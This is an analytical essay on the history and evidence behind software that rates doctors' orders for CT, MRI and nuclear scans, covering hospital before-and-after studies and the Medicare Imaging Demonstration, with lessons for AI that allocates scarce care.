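# Computerized gatekeeping of medical scans: why it has struggled, and what that means for AI that allocates scarce care

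## How software came to check doctors' orders for scans

Computerized gatekeeping of medical scans is the use of software to discourage doctors from ordering scans that probably will not help the patient. The software runs inside the electronic system that clinicians use to order tests. It rates each scan request and can show a warning if the rating is low, usually with a suggestion of a better test. Software that advises clinicians as they place orders is called clinical decision support. The programs in this history cover advanced imaging (CT, MRI, PET and other nuclear medicine scans), which costs far more than an ordinary X-ray. US hospitals began installing them in the early 2000s. In 2014 Congress tied payment by Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, to their use, but Medicare dropped the requirement in 2024 before ever enforcing it.

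Imaging is therefore one of the longest trials of software meant to steer trained users away from something they want. Designers of AI systems that allocate scarce care will face the same task, and much of what can go wrong has already happened in radiology.

### Why scans count as scarce

People usually mention the financial cost of scans. In 2014 the average Medicare enrollee had about 0.9 advanced scans, and the program spent over $4 billion on them, according to *Clinical decision support for high-cost imaging* (Doyle, Abraham and colleagues, 2019), a randomized trial run mostly by economists at MIT. That sum excludes the follow-up care that scans lead to.

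A cancelled scan does not save its full price, though. Carriero, D'Argenzio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imaging Overuse*, a review by Italian radiologists, point out that the hospital still pays for the machine, the building and the staff. The gain depends on how the hospital uses the free slot. The scarce resource is therefore mostly capacity, because a scan of little value takes up machine time and a radiologist's reading time while a patient with a better reason for a scan waits. At one institution in the review, the number of CT and MRI images each radiologist had to read per minute rose from 2.9 to 16.1 between 1999 and 2010.

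Researchers disagree about whether the United States is running short of that reading time. In a 2026 article in *JAMA Health Forum*, the Harvard economist David Cutler and colleagues argued that declining use of imaging had let the country meet demand without more radiologists. Researchers at the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, which studies radiology policy, responded in October that the article relied on data ending in 2016 and that CT and MRI use among Medicare patients had grown substantially since then (Gonzalez 2026, *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce*). The institute is not neutral about the demand for radiologists, but its objection to the age of the data is fair.

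Scans can also harm patients. CT uses ionizing radiation, and the cohort study EPI-CT found that brain cancer became more common as the dose rose. The link held when the researchers counted only cancers found more than five years after the first scan. That makes it less likely that undiagnosed tumors had prompted the scans, though an observational study cannot prove that the radiation caused the cancers. Scans can also reveal things nobody was looking for, such as a small lump. Some of these findings are useful, but others lead to more scans, referrals, worry and occasionally an operation for something that would never have caused trouble.

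### How much imaging is unnecessary

The usual estimate is that about 30% of scans are unnecessary, but it is poorly sourced. Doyle and colleagues cite "as much as 30%", and their three references for it are a consumer magazine, a trade article from 2000 and a review of computerized ordering. The wider range of 20% to 50% has similarly weak sources. Rao and Levin, in *The Overuse of Diagnostic Imaging and the Choosing Wisely Initiative* (2012), attribute it to America's Health Insurance Plans (AHIP), the trade group of US insurers. The group's 2008 report drew on published data, but it also promoted radiology benefit managers, the companies that insurers hire to screen requests for scans, according to AuntMinnie's *AHIP report touts RBMs to control imaging costs* (2008). For children's CT, the common figure is 10% to 30%, which *Appropriate Use*, a web page of the US Food and Drug Administration,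 traces to an informal estimate at a 2001 conference. These numbers may be right, but their sources don't justify how long they have been repeated. A radiology news site was still giving "two to five out of every 10" in September 2026.

Audits of actual orders are better evidence, but their results vary widely. RAND, a research organization, evaluated a federal demonstration of the software and found that 4% to 26% of the scans it could rate were inappropriate, depending on the scan and the institution. Carriero and colleagues found that 25% of 2,498 head CT requests at an Italian emergency department were usually not appropriate; another 410 requests contained too little information to rate. Logan, Pike and colleagues (2019), in *What do we really know about the appropriateness of radiation emitting imaging*, pooled audits of CTs for low back pain and found that 54% were appropriate, though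 the underlying studies had a high risk of bias. Kjelle, Andersen and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and quantifying low-value diagnostic imaging internationally*, reviewed 370 studies and found that the share of low-value imaging ranged from 2% to 100%. That range mostly reflects which scans and patients the researchers studied and what they counted as low-value.

Unnecessary scans are hard to count. The most common measure in those 370 studies was yield, the share of scans that find the condition looked for. But a scan that finds nothing may still have been the right scan if it ruled out something serious. In one lumbar MRI study in the review, 93% of the referrals fitted the guidelines, but only 13% of the scans found anything a doctor could act on. For head CT in patients with headache, the studies reported relevant findings in 2% to 8%. Whether the other scans were wasteful depends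 on what those few findings were and on whether a doctor could have picked out those patients without the scan. Carriero and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports local audits but does not establish a universal fraction of imaging that can safely be cut.

### Why clinicians order them anyway

The doctor seeing the patient is thinking about that 2% to 8%. *Why clinicians overtest*, a review of 65 articles, cites a survey of US emergency physicians in which 97% had ordered advanced scans they believed unnecessary, because they feared a lawsuit and feared missing an unlikely diagnosis. It is less clear how much each fear contributes. Rao and Levin put malpractice law first among the causes and think the problem will not be solved without reforming it, but the review lists several studies in which malpractice was not a major driver. If doctors are more afraid of harming a patient than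 of being sued, legal reform would change less than Rao and Levin hope.

Patients also put pressure on doctors to order scans. *Challenging Encounters*, a February 2026 review of how patients influence general practitioners, describes doctors who relied heavily on imaging when the diagnosis was uncertain and the patient anxious, even without the warning signs that guidelines require. Lack of time has the same effect. *Methodology for ESR iGuide content* (2019), a paper on the European Society of Radiology's own ordering software, acknowledges that getting a scan can be faster than examining a patient carefully in a busy emergency room or explaining at length why a scan would not help.

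Payment also encourages scanning, because clinicians seldom lose anything by ordering a scan and some gain by it. HealthDay's *Odds of Imaging Order Higher When Clinicians Self Interpret* (2026) reported a study by Eric Christensen and colleagues at the Neiman Institute of 24.2 million office visits by Medicare patients. Imaging followed 13.6% of the visits, and the ordering clinician also interpreted a third of the images, a service Medicare pays for. The odds of ordering imaging were 2.88 times as high for clinicians who always interpreted their own images as for those who never did. Christensen estimates that office imaging could fall by 17% if clinicians stopped interpreting their own images, according to the institute's press release, *Study Finds Substantially Higher Imaging Use* (Gonzalez 2026).

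The 17% figure depends on the assumption that reading one's own scans causes the extra orders. Some of the causation surely runs the other way, since a specialist whose patients need ultrasound has good reason to learn to read it. The institute's field also stands to gain any readings that other doctors lose. The ratio was 3.51 for ultrasound but only 1.54 for MRI, so the financial incentive seems to matter least for the expensive kind of scan that the software covers. Still, the study is very large, and the association appeared for every type of imaging.

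Few of these motives have much to do with not knowing the guidelines. Some doctors don't know them, as Rao and Levin say, but an alert that supplies a rating doesn't address the risk of a lawsuit, pressure from an anxious patient or the incentive of a fee.

### One order, step by step

Suppose a doctor at Aurora Health Care, the Wisconsin hospital system where Doyle and colleagues ran their trial, wants a head CT for a patient with an ordinary headache. The doctor selects the scan, "CT Head/Brain", and then chooses "Headache" from a fixed list of indications, or clinical reasons for the scan. The system does not accept a reason in the doctor's own words. It sends the scan, the indication and the patient's age and sex to a program called ACR Select, which finds the matching rule and returns an appropriateness score from 1 to 9, usually within a second or two. A head CT scores 3 for "headache"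 and 9 for "thunderclap headache", the sudden and violent kind. If no rule matches, the order goes through unrated and without advice.

For most of the trial, Aurora showed an alert only if the order scored below 7 and another scan scored higher for the same indication. Researchers call an order that meets such a rule a targeted scan. The alert window showed the order's score, color-coded red for 1–3, yellow for 4–6 and green for 7–9, and up to seven alternatives with their own scores. The doctor could follow a link to the evidence, and could keep the order, cancel it or replace it with one of the alternatives. Keeping the order was the default.

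The headache example also shows a gap in the design. Doctors have few better-supported reasons to skip a scan. The American College of Radiology (ACR), the radiologists' professional society, put imaging for headache without risk factors on its 2012 list of overused tests. The ACR criteria now list fifteen kinds of imaging for a headache with no warning signs and rate all of them "usually not appropriate", so the right advice is to order no scan. An alert designed to suggest a better scan has none to suggest for this patient, and a rule that triggers only when another scan scores higher may let the order through without an alert.

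### Where the scores come from

The ACR introduced its ratings, the Appropriateness Criteria, in 1993, and by its count they now cover 277 topics and 4,100 clinical scenarios. Ratings of this sort are called appropriate use criteria. For years doctors had to look up the ACR's ratings, and Rao and Levin observed in 2012 that many doctors outside radiology did not know they existed. Putting the ratings into the ordering system was meant to fix that by showing them automatically.

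A panel of experts sets each score, using a procedure that ACR (2021) adapted from a RAND and UCLA method. Panelists read a summary of the published evidence on a clinical scenario and rate each possible scan from 1 to 9, anonymously, so that a senior colleague's opinion carries no extra weight. The median becomes the score. If the ratings are too far apart, the panel holds a conference call to check that everyone has understood the scenario, and then votes again. If the members still disagree, the scan gets a 5. Scores of 1 to 3 mean "usually not appropriate", 4 to 6 "may be appropriate" and 7 to 9 "usually appropriate".

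A yellow score can mean that benefit and risk are about even, that the evidence is poor, or that the experts could not agree, and a doctor who sees a 5 can't tell which. The scores also leave out cost. Under the RAND/UCLA definition, a scan is appropriate if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm by a wide enough margin, "exclusive of cost". The European version of the criteria, which covers over 1,600 indications and changed the ACR's category in fewer than a tenth of cases, leaves out cost too. Hospitals and Medicare adopted the scores partly to save money, even though the scores don't account for cost or for who else is waiting for the machine.

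### Who can say no

Aurora's alert was a soft stop, one that the clinician can dismiss with a click or, in some systems, by typing a reason. No one other than the clinician ordering the scan can refuse it. Hospitals have mostly chosen soft stops. *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders*, a review of eight systems for checking spine imaging, found them in seven.

A hard stop blocks the order unless the clinician changes it or gets approval. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* gives the example of calling a specialist. This lets the hospital refuse an order, but the call takes the clinician's time and delays the patient's care. The delay can be serious. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review, mentions a drug-ordering alert, close to a hard stop, that delayed treatment by clinically important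 amounts of time.

Prior authorization moves the decision outside the hospital. The insurer, or a benefit manager working for it, must approve the scan beforehand, or the insurer will not pay. The doctor can still order the scan, but someone has to justify it, and Diagnostic Imaging's *What Can Radiologists Really Do About Unnecessary Imaging?* quotes the complaint that the phone call may come several days after the visit. Rao and Levin, who criticize overuse, say these programs are unpopular with clinicians but help to control inappropriate imaging.

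On paper the soft stop is the most attractive of these arrangements because it is cheap and quick and leaves the doctor in charge, but the evidence is mixed on whether it changes anything. Doyle and colleagues cite a series of before-and-after studies in which installing decision support coincided with declines of 50% to 80% in scans rated likely inappropriate. They also cite the Medicare Imaging Demonstration, a federal test evaluated by RAND, which found little or no effect. The programs were similar in kind and used similar criteria. Either the hospitals with large declines did something the demonstration did not, or the declines attributed to the software had other causes.

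## Before-and-after studies at hospitals that installed the software

Most of the early evidence for the software came from hospitals that installed it and compared their own scanning before and after. *The impact of computerized provider order entry systems on medical-imaging services* (Georgiou, Prgomet and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 14 studies, ten of which had this design. Eight of the 14 reported benefits, such as fewer tests, from software that steered doctors toward guidelines. The most cited results come from Massachusetts General Hospital and Brigham and Women's Hospital, both in Boston, and from Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle.

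A large decline in one of these studies can mean a small change in how much scanning a hospital does. Rosenthal and colleagues reported in 2006 that low-scoring scans at Massachusetts General fell from 6% to 2% of costly scans after the hospital began showing doctors the scores. That is a drop of two-thirds, the kind of figure behind the 50% to 80% declines that Doyle and colleagues cite, but it amounts to only four of every hundred costly scans. Total scanning may fall by even less, because a doctor who gives up a low-scoring scan may order a higher-scoring one instead.

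*Clinical Decision Support* (Zygmont, Ikuta and colleagues, 2023), a review by a task force of academic radiologists, describes two later hospital studies in which orders scored better but the number of scans did not fall. In a 2018 study of inpatients and emergency patients, red orders fell from 11% to 5% of the total while the number of scans per month rose. In a 2015 study of over 33,000 inpatient requests, the share of green orders rose from 76% to 82%, but doctors ordered as many scans as before.

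### Advice that doctors could dismiss

Until late 2001, doctors at Massachusetts General ordered outpatient scans by phone, fax or paper. The hospital then began moving orders to a web form where doctors ticked the reason for the scan. In late 2004 it added a second screen for CT, MRI and nuclear heart scans that showed the order's score and the scores of alternatives. The clinic could go ahead with the order whatever the score.

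Sistrom, Dang and colleagues (2009), in *Effect of Computerized Order Entry with Integrated Decision Support on the Growth*, counted the hospital's outpatient scans in each of 29 quarters from late 2000 to late 2007. They fitted separate straight lines to the quarters before and after the scores were introduced, adjusting for the number of outpatient visits, and tested whether the slope had changed. CT growth slowed from about 12% a year to 1%, and MRI growth from 12% to 7%.

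Ultrasound growth also slowed, from 9% to 4%, although the software never scored ultrasound. Quarterly growth fell by 1.3 percentage points for ultrasound and 2.75 for CT, so the ultrasound slowdown was nearly half as large as CT's. Sistrom and colleagues attribute the ultrasound result to a "gatekeeper effect", in which any extra step in ordering deters some people, even if it wasn't designed to. That is plausible, but the timing fits poorly. The hospital had been rolling out the form since 2001, and the fitted lines bend in late 2004, when only the other scans gained a new step. A general slowdown in imaging would produce the same pattern.

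The raw counts are more favorable to the software. Per 1,000 outpatient visits, there were 28 CTs in 2001, 38 in 2004 and 34 in 2007, while ultrasounds rose from 27 to 33 and were at 32 in 2007. So something held back CT in particular, and the scores are one possible reason. Another is that the hospital had contracts in which regional insurers waived prior authorization, some of which tied payments to the doctors' group to a reduction in high-cost imaging. Doctors were also growing more worried about radiation from CT, and some patients may have gone to other imaging centers, whose scans the counts would miss. The hospital had also licensed its scoring rules to a software company, so it had a financial interest in the result.

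Results were less convincing at other places that relied on advice alone. Blackmore and Mecklenburg (2012), in *Taking charge of imaging*, describe a pilot at five large medical groups in Minnesota where imaging growth fell to almost nothing. But growth seems to have fallen before the software arrived, and many of the sites were introducing prior authorization at the same time. In Manitoba, doctors dropped fewer than 1% of the scans that the software graded inappropriate. Blackmore and Mecklenburg argue for the firmer system built at Virginia Mason, where they work, but they report the weaknesses of the Minnesota data fairly.

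The largest study of advice is *Improved Appropriateness of Advanced Diagnostic Imaging After Implementation of Clinical Decision Support* (Chepelev, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which used records from one vendor's software at 288 US institutions. It followed 10,123 clinicians through their first 200 recorded orders and found that red orders fell from 15.6% of the first ten to 12.6% of the last ten. The records start with the software, so they don't show what these clinicians ordered without it. The researchers also acknowledge that the whole improvement could come from clinicians learning which reasons to enter to get a good score.

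### Lung-clot scans and the check that yield provides

The Brigham studies looked only at CT pulmonary angiography, a CT of the lung's arteries that doctors order when they suspect a clot. There is good evidence on who needs this scan. A validated rule estimates the chance of a clot from the patient's signs and history, and a normal result on a blood test called D-dimer makes a clot unlikely in patients at low risk. The Brigham built the rule and the blood test into its ordering system as a soft stop.

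*Clinical Decision Support for Imaging* (Khorasani, 2014), the Brigham's own summary of its research, reports that Raja and colleagues (2012) found that use of the scan in the emergency department fell by 20% over two years and yield rose by 69%. *Effect of Evidence-based Clinical Decision Support on the Use and Yield* (Dunne, Ip and colleagues, 2015) covered 272,374 inpatient admissions between 2007 and 2012. Scans fell from 26.0 to 22.8 per 1,000 admissions, or 12.3%, within a month of installation and stayed down for the next 32 months. Yield rose by 16.3%, which could easily be chance.

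A newer study covers nine emergency departments of Mass General Brigham, the system that now includes both Boston hospitals. The system built its tool in two weeks in June 2022, because of a worldwide shortage of the contrast dye that these scans need. *CT Pulmonary Angiogram Clinical Pretest Probability Tool* (Rosovsky, Isabelle and colleagues, 2024) compared the year before with the year after, covering about 932,000 visits. According to Radiology Business' *Clinical decision support significantly reduces volume of CT pulmonary angiogram requests*, doctors scanned patients in 3.26% of visits before and 2.79% after, a relative fall of 14.5%. Yield was essentially unchanged, at 9.25% before and 8.92% after.

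These yields can be used to check whether the software removed only scans that would have found nothing. If it did, the same number of clots would be found in fewer scans, and yield would rise by an amount that depends only on how far scans fell. A 20% fall in scans, for example, would raise yield by 25% (1/0.8 = 1.25).

| Study | Fall in scans | Rise in yield if every dropped scan was negative | Actual change in yield |
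|---|---|---|---|
| Brigham emergency department (Raja) | 20% | 25% | up 69% |
| Brigham inpatients (Dunne) | 12.3% | 14% | up 16.3%, not significant |
| Nine emergency departments (Rosovsky) | 14.5% | 17% | down 4%, in effect unchanged |

The inpatient result is about what a working filter would produce, though the estimate of yield is too imprecise to prove it. The rise in yield in the Brigham emergency department is too large for filtering alone to explain. With a fifth fewer scans and a yield 69% higher, doctors there were finding about a third more clots per visit than before. They may have started scanning patients with clots whom they used to miss, the patients may have been sicker, or better scanners may have been picking up smaller clots.

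The 2022–23 result is troubling because doctors found about 3.0 clots per 1,000 visits before the tool and 2.5 after. COVID may explain the drop, since the infection makes clots more likely and more of the severe pandemic fell in the first year. Rosovsky and colleagues call COVID a major confounding factor. But some of the missing scans might have found clots, and a comparison of two years cannot rule that out. The dye shortage also complicates the comparison, because doctors who know that dye is scarce have a reason to scan less with or without an alert. A companion study of inpatients, described in Radiology Business' *Clinical decision support significantly reduces use of CT for pulmonary embolism*, also found no change in yield (15.2% before and 16.5% after).

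At another large referral hospital, Abdullah Khan and colleagues found no significant change in the yield of emergency lung-clot scans between 2016 and 2022, according to AuntMinnie's *How useful is clinical decision support software for CTPA orders*.

### Making someone answer for the order

Some hospitals still let doctors order scans that the software scored poorly, but made doing so less convenient. Massachusetts General did this after a few years in which the software only gave advice. At first, nurses and office assistants could place scan orders for a doctor even when the score was low, as the lead researcher, Vartan Vartanians, explained in AuntMinnie's *Specific decision support reduces unnecessary outpatient imaging*. This meant an office assistant could be the only person who saw the warning, and an assistant cannot decide that a patient doesn't need an MRI. The hospital then required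 the responsible clinician to authorize every low-scoring order personally. Vartanians and colleagues published the results in 2010, and Blackmore and Mecklenburg summarize them as some improvement in the appropriateness of scans.

Requiring doctors to justify repeat scans had a modest effect. The Brigham had an alert that appeared when a doctor ordered a CT for a patient who had had one of the same part of the body in the previous 90 days. Khorasani reports that it appeared on 40% of CT orders and that doctors ignored it 95% of the time. When the hospital made doctors give a clinical justification for overriding the alert, they cancelled about 1 in 13 repeat CTs, according to Khorasani's summary of a 2014 study by O'Connor and colleagues.

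The Brigham went much further for the patients of one large insurer. In 2004 it signed a contract that put it at financial risk for the cost of their care, and the insurer agreed to waive prior authorization if the hospital ran its own program. Ip, Schneider and colleagues (2013) describe the program in *Impact of Provider-led, Technology-enabled Radiology Management Program on Imaging*. If the software rated a scan as being of uncertain or little use, the doctor had to talk to a specialist radiologist before completing the order, which happened with 15.7% of orders. Primary care doctors received quarterly reports comparing their use of costly scans with their peers' use, and a radiologist reviewed a sample of past orders with the heaviest users. The ordering doctor always made the final decision.

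Costly scans fell from 30.7 to 27.0 per 1,000 patients per month, or 12%, over the five years that followed. Ip and colleagues counted scans from the insurer's claims, which, unlike the Massachusetts General counts, included scans that patients had elsewhere. But they had only one year of data from before the program, too little to show the existing trend. CT fell by about 17% and nuclear heart scans by 43%, while MRI stayed level. CT and nuclear scans use radiation and MRI does not, so growing fear of radiation would have produced the same pattern, as the researchers partly acknowledge. They also say they cannot separate the software's effect from that of the phone calls, reports and visits, and they rate leadership and culture as at least as important as the software.

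Khorasani argues from the Brigham's other results that adding consequences to advice helps a lot. With advice alone, about 75% of orders for lung-clot CT and for head CT after minor injury followed the evidence, up from about 50%. For MRI of the lower back in primary care, where the hospital added calls to a radiologist and peer comparisons, 96% of orders followed the evidence, and use of the scan fell by 12.3%. These are different scans ordered by different doctors, so the consequences may not explain the whole gap between 75% and 96%. Kalra, Bernardo and colleagues (2024) report in *Justification* that costly outpatient scans at Massachusetts General fell even more under a program of this kind, by 28% between 2007 and 2013, but that some studies found such early reductions to be temporary.

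Yale-New Haven Hospital tried using radiologists instead of software alerts. The radiologists reviewed more than 79,000 outpatient CT and MRI requests and asked the ordering clinician for a change if they saw a better choice. Clinicians accepted 82% of the suggested changes, and staffing cost about $50 a day, according to Health Imaging's *Man vs. machine*. The researchers compared this with reports that doctors ignore as many as 99% of software alerts and concluded that radiologists have more influence than software.

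I'd be wary of the size of that gap.

The radiologists asked for changes to 2.9% of CT orders and 5.2% of MRI orders, so with 82% acceptance they changed between two and four orders in every hundred. The 99% figure comes from one group in the Medicare demonstration, where 94% of the alerts called for no action, for instance because the order already complied. Doctors there changed 1.1% of their orders. The radiologists still did better, but by a factor of two to four. Many of their changes were easy to accept. The most common was to drop one of two passes through the scanner, so the patient still got a scan, but only with contrast dye.

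### Virginia Mason's hard stop

Virginia Mason's ordering system denied a scan if the doctor's answers on a short form did not meet the hospital's rules, although specialists could override it. The hospital added forms for MRI of the lower back and head in 2005, and one for sinus CT in 2007. Its managers had asked local employers and insurers where care cost too much, and were told back pain, headaches and sinus trouble.

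Blackmore and colleagues published the results in 2011. Head MRI for headache fell by 23.2%, lower-back MRI by 23.4% and sinus CT by 26.8%, according to AuntMinnie's *Clinical decision-support tools reduce unnecessary imaging*. These declines are more impressive than the result at Massachusetts General, where the number of scans only grew more slowly. The declines in head MRI and sinus CT lasted. Lower-back MRI rose again by about 3% a year through 2009, a pace that would undo the decline in about nine years.

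The hospital also gave doctors something else to offer when a scan was not advised, which an alert alone does not do. A patient with back pain could quickly see a physical therapist or a spine specialist, and a patient with headaches could see a neurologist. Radiologists were salaried, so they lost no income when scans fell. Robert Mecklenburg, a co-author, said that the number of back-pain patients had quadrupled in several years and that the extra visits more than made up for the lost MRI revenue. The staff were also used to standard procedures, because the hospital had modeled its management on Toyota's. Blackmore told the trade publication HealthLeaders that a less integrated organization might find the system harder to introduce.

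Firmer systems generally had larger effects. Manitoba's advice stopped under 1% of inappropriate scans, the Brigham's program of calls and reports cut costly scans by 12%, and Virginia Mason's refusals cut three kinds of scan by about a quarter. But the Brigham's advice on lung clots, which doctors could dismiss, cut scans by 12% to 20%, at least as much as its program of calls and reports. That advice and Virginia Mason's rules covered common scans with strong evidence behind them, while Manitoba bought a commercial system that covered everything. Virginia Mason's system was the firmest, but it was also the most narrowly aimed and had the most support around it, so these studies do not show how much the refusals themselves contributed.

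### How a slowing trend passes for an effect

Imaging in the United States was also changing in these years for reasons other than the software. Zygmont and colleagues report that use of advanced imaging reached historic highs in the early 2000s, after which growth declined and then leveled off. A 2005 law cut what Medicare paid for scans, insurers required prior authorization more often, and patients paid a larger share of the bill. Payers also merged some billing codes, which lowers the number of billed scans even if patients get the same care.

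Suppose a hospital does 10,000 scans a year, and growth in scans is slowing by three percentage points every year for reasons unrelated to software. At the end of year 3, the hospital installs the software, which has no effect.

| Year | Growth | Scans | Scans if the earlier 9% growth had continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 11,200 | |
| 2 | 9% | 12,208 | |
| 3 | 6% | 12,940 | |
| 4 (software running) | 3% | 13,329 | 14,105 |
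| 5 | 0% | 13,329 | 15,375 |
| 6 | −3% | 12,929 | 16,758 |

Average growth in scans was 9% before installation and zero after. The software's true effect is zero, but one line drawn through the first three years and another through the last three will show a sharp bend when the software was installed. Extending the first line to year 6 gives 16,758 scans, which makes the software appear to have prevented 3,829 of them, or 23%. The error comes from assuming that growth would have stayed at 9%. More data of the same kind would not fix it, but a comparison hospital without the software would, because its growth would have slowed as well.

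Sistrom and colleagues use national figures to address the possibility that CT growth was slowing everywhere. Growth in CT scans per Medicare patient, excluding head scans, slowed only from 12.1% to 10.0%, while CT growth at their own hospital almost stopped. This is a good argument that the national trend does not fully explain the slowdown at Massachusetts General, but it doesn't rule out local causes such as the insurers' contracts. The ultrasound figures suggest that some of the slowdown came from local causes that affected imaging generally.

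Timing can also mislead because hospitals tend to act when a problem is at its worst. Massachusetts General did 14,293 outpatient CTs in the quarter when it switched on the scores, its highest count until the spring of 2007. Counts are likely to fall after an unusually high quarter, whatever the hospital installs.

Massachusetts General, the Brigham and Virginia Mason all had leaders who wanted less imaging and payers or employers who were pressing for it. Such hospitals would probably have reduced scans somewhat without the software, and they are also where it has the best chance of working. Their results are therefore a poor guide to what would happen at a hospital that installed the same product because a regulation required it.

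Failures are also less likely to reach a journal, because a hospital that saw no change had little reason to write it up. Khan's finding of no change in yield became known through a conference poster. The software that Chepelev and colleagues studied was running at 288 institutions, but at most a few dozen hospitals have published a before-and-after comparison of any product. The favorable studies often came from staff at the hospital that had built the system. None of this means that anyone misreported results.

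### Where the design is still useful

A before-and-after study is most convincing when the change is sudden. National trends and worries about radiation build up over years, so they don't explain why lung-clot scans among the Brigham's inpatients fell 12% in a month. The decline in the Brigham's emergency department was larger, but it is weaker evidence because it took two years.

The design also works well for studying a rule change at a hospital that already has the software. When Massachusetts General stopped letting assistants place low-scoring orders, and when the Brigham began asking for a reason, the doctors, patients and scores stayed much the same. Those studies provide little evidence on whether the software reduces imaging overall, but decent evidence on the added effect of a particular obstacle to ordering.

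Adding even one comparison site makes a before-and-after study much stronger. Zygmont and colleagues describe a study of emergency patients with suspected kidney stones in which CT use fell from 24% to 15% after the hospital installed the software. CT use did not change at a control site over the same period, so a trend affecting both sites cannot explain the drop. The hospital that got the software may still have been more motivated, and only random assignment removes that concern. When Aurora assigned clinicians at random, targeted scans fell 6%.

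## The Medicare Imaging Demonstration, 2011 to 2013

In 2008 Congress commissioned its own test of the software, the Medicare Imaging Demonstration, which ran from October 2011 to September 2013. Unlike most of the hospital studies, it compared doctors who got the software with similar doctors who did not. It included community practices as well as academic hospitals, so it is a better guide to what an ordinary clinic could expect. The law excluded prior authorization, so the software could only give advice, which doctors were free to ignore. *Medicare Imaging Demonstration Final Evaluation* (Timbie, Hussey and colleagues, 2014), RAND's report for Congress, concluded that the advice reduced scanning slightly, if at all.

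### How the test worked

Five organizations recruited medical practices in eight states and supplied them with software. Four were health systems: Brigham and Women's Hospital, Henry Ford in Detroit, Maine Medical Center and the University of Wisconsin. The fifth, National Imaging Associates, manages scan requests for insurers.

The *Medicare Imaging Demonstration Fact Sheet* (2014), from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, lists the 12 common scans the demonstration covered: CTs of the brain, sinuses, chest, lower back, abdomen, pelvis, and abdomen and pelvis together; MRIs of the brain, lower back, knee and shoulder; and a nuclear heart scan. CMS chose scans that cost Medicare a lot and for which medical societies had published criteria. Each organization could pick its own software, but all had to load the same criteria.

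For the first six months, the software rated clinicians' orders without showing them the ratings. For the next 18 months, it showed the rating as soon as a clinician placed an order. It labeled each rated order "appropriate", "uncertain" or "inappropriate", matching the green, yellow and red bands, and listed any scans that scored better. Clinicians only had to confirm an order to go ahead, and Medicare paid for the scan whatever its score. Practices received money for taking part, but the amount did not depend on how many scans they ordered.

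The silent phase provided a record of how clinicians' orders scored before the advice began, which Chepelev and colleagues lacked. This baseline was imperfect because the Brigham had used such software for years, so any earlier gains would not show up. Advice was also delayed in several practices of one organization, where off-site staff received the ratings and passed them back to the clinician, often days later and sometimes after the scan.

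The demonstration's 5,128 clinicians, 3,916 of them physicians, placed 139,757 orders for nearly 80,000 patients. Two-thirds of the clinicians placed fewer than 20 orders in two years, so many saw very little advice. RAND divided the five organizations into seven groups of more similar size and labeled them with randomly assigned letters to keep the participants anonymous.

### Orders the software could not rate

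The software rated only 35% of the orders. For the rest, it displayed "not covered by guidelines" after the clinician had already filled in the form.

The Lewin Group, the contractor that ran the demonstration, had predicted far better coverage, between 53% and 89% depending on the scan. It expected the software to rate 84% of lower-back MRI orders, but the software rated 39% during the feedback phase. Nuclear heart scans had the highest coverage, at 63%, compared with a predicted 89%. Coverage was low for the two most common orders. The software rated 37% of chest CT orders, which made up 29% of all orders, and about a fifth of orders for CT of the abdomen and pelvis together, which made up another 22%.

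Earlier studies had already found that guidelines often could not be applied to scan orders. Timbie and colleagues' review describes a center that screened MRI requests and could not apply the American College of Radiology's criteria to 41% of them. At a children's hospital in Winnipeg, only 19% of orders had a relevant guideline.

Some orders had no rating because nobody had written a criterion for the patient's situation. Doctors often repeat chest and abdominal CTs to follow a cancer, and RAND later recommended that guidelines deal separately with first and repeat scans. In other cases a criterion may have existed but the software failed to find it. In some versions the clinician had to pick a reason from long menus, and in others the clinician answered a series of questions until the software could match the patient to a criterion. The choice between these designs does not explain the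 differences in coverage, since the three groups with menus got ratings for 19%, 20% and 70% of their orders in the feedback phase.

Clinicians could also avoid a rating by choosing "other reason" or typing in a reason of their own. Participants told RAND that this happened, but RAND had no data on how often. RAND also could not examine the matching rules, because each organization treated them as its intellectual property.

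### What happened to 1,000 orders

The totals from the feedback phase show how few orders the advice could affect. This table scales them to 1,000 orders.

| Stage | Orders |
|---|---|
| Clinician enters an order | 1,000 |
| Software can rate it | 345 |
| Rating is "inappropriate" | 25 |
| Rating is "inappropriate" and the software offers another scan | 10 |
| Rating is "inappropriate" and the clinician changes or cancels the order | 2 |

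In the silent phase, about 40 of every 1,000 orders would have been rated "inappropriate". During the feedback phase, clinicians entered 2,908 such orders and changed or cancelled 213 of them (7%). Most groups changed or cancelled between about 2% and 10%, but one group cancelled 18%.

Of the 213 orders, clinicians cancelled 78, replaced 52 with an appropriate scan, and replaced 40 with another scan also rated inappropriate.

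Clinicians changed or cancelled 11% of inappropriate orders when the software suggested another scan and 5% when it did not. In group G, they changed 32% of orders with a suggestion and under 1% without one. But the software had an alternative for only 39% of inappropriate orders, because it never recommended doing without a scan, which is the right advice in the headache example. For nuclear heart scans, it had an alternative less than 2% of the time.

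Clinicians were somewhat more willing to reconsider orders rated "uncertain". They changed or cancelled 11% of these, perhaps because the software could suggest an alternative for almost four in five. Most of the orders they changed were therefore ones rated "uncertain", and replacing one scan with another does not free up a machine.

### Why better scores need not mean better ordering

Among rated orders, the share rated appropriate rose from 73.7% in the silent phase to 80.7% in the feedback phase. It rose in six of the seven groups, and the seventh had started with the highest share. This is the evaluation's most favorable result, but there are two reasons to doubt that care improved that much.

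Most of the seven-point gain in the share of rated orders that were appropriate was there before clinicians saw a rating for the order. In the feedback phase, 79.6% of rated orders were already appropriate when first entered, so changes made in response to the advice added only about one point. Clinicians may have learned from earlier alerts which scans were justified, or they may have learned which reasons earned a good score. Timbie and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, writing that clinicians adjusted their ordering "or at least" their explanations for it.

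The improvement also came early and then stopped. Between the last 90 days before feedback began and the first 90 days of feedback, the share of all orders, rated and unrated, that were inappropriate fell for 344 clinicians and rose for 210. Between the first and second 90 days of feedback, it fell for 230 and rose for 231. Clinicians who placed 50 or more orders improved by 6.8 points, not much more than the 5.6 points for those who placed fewer than 20. If clinicians had been steadily learning from the advice, those who saw more of it should have improved by a wider margin.

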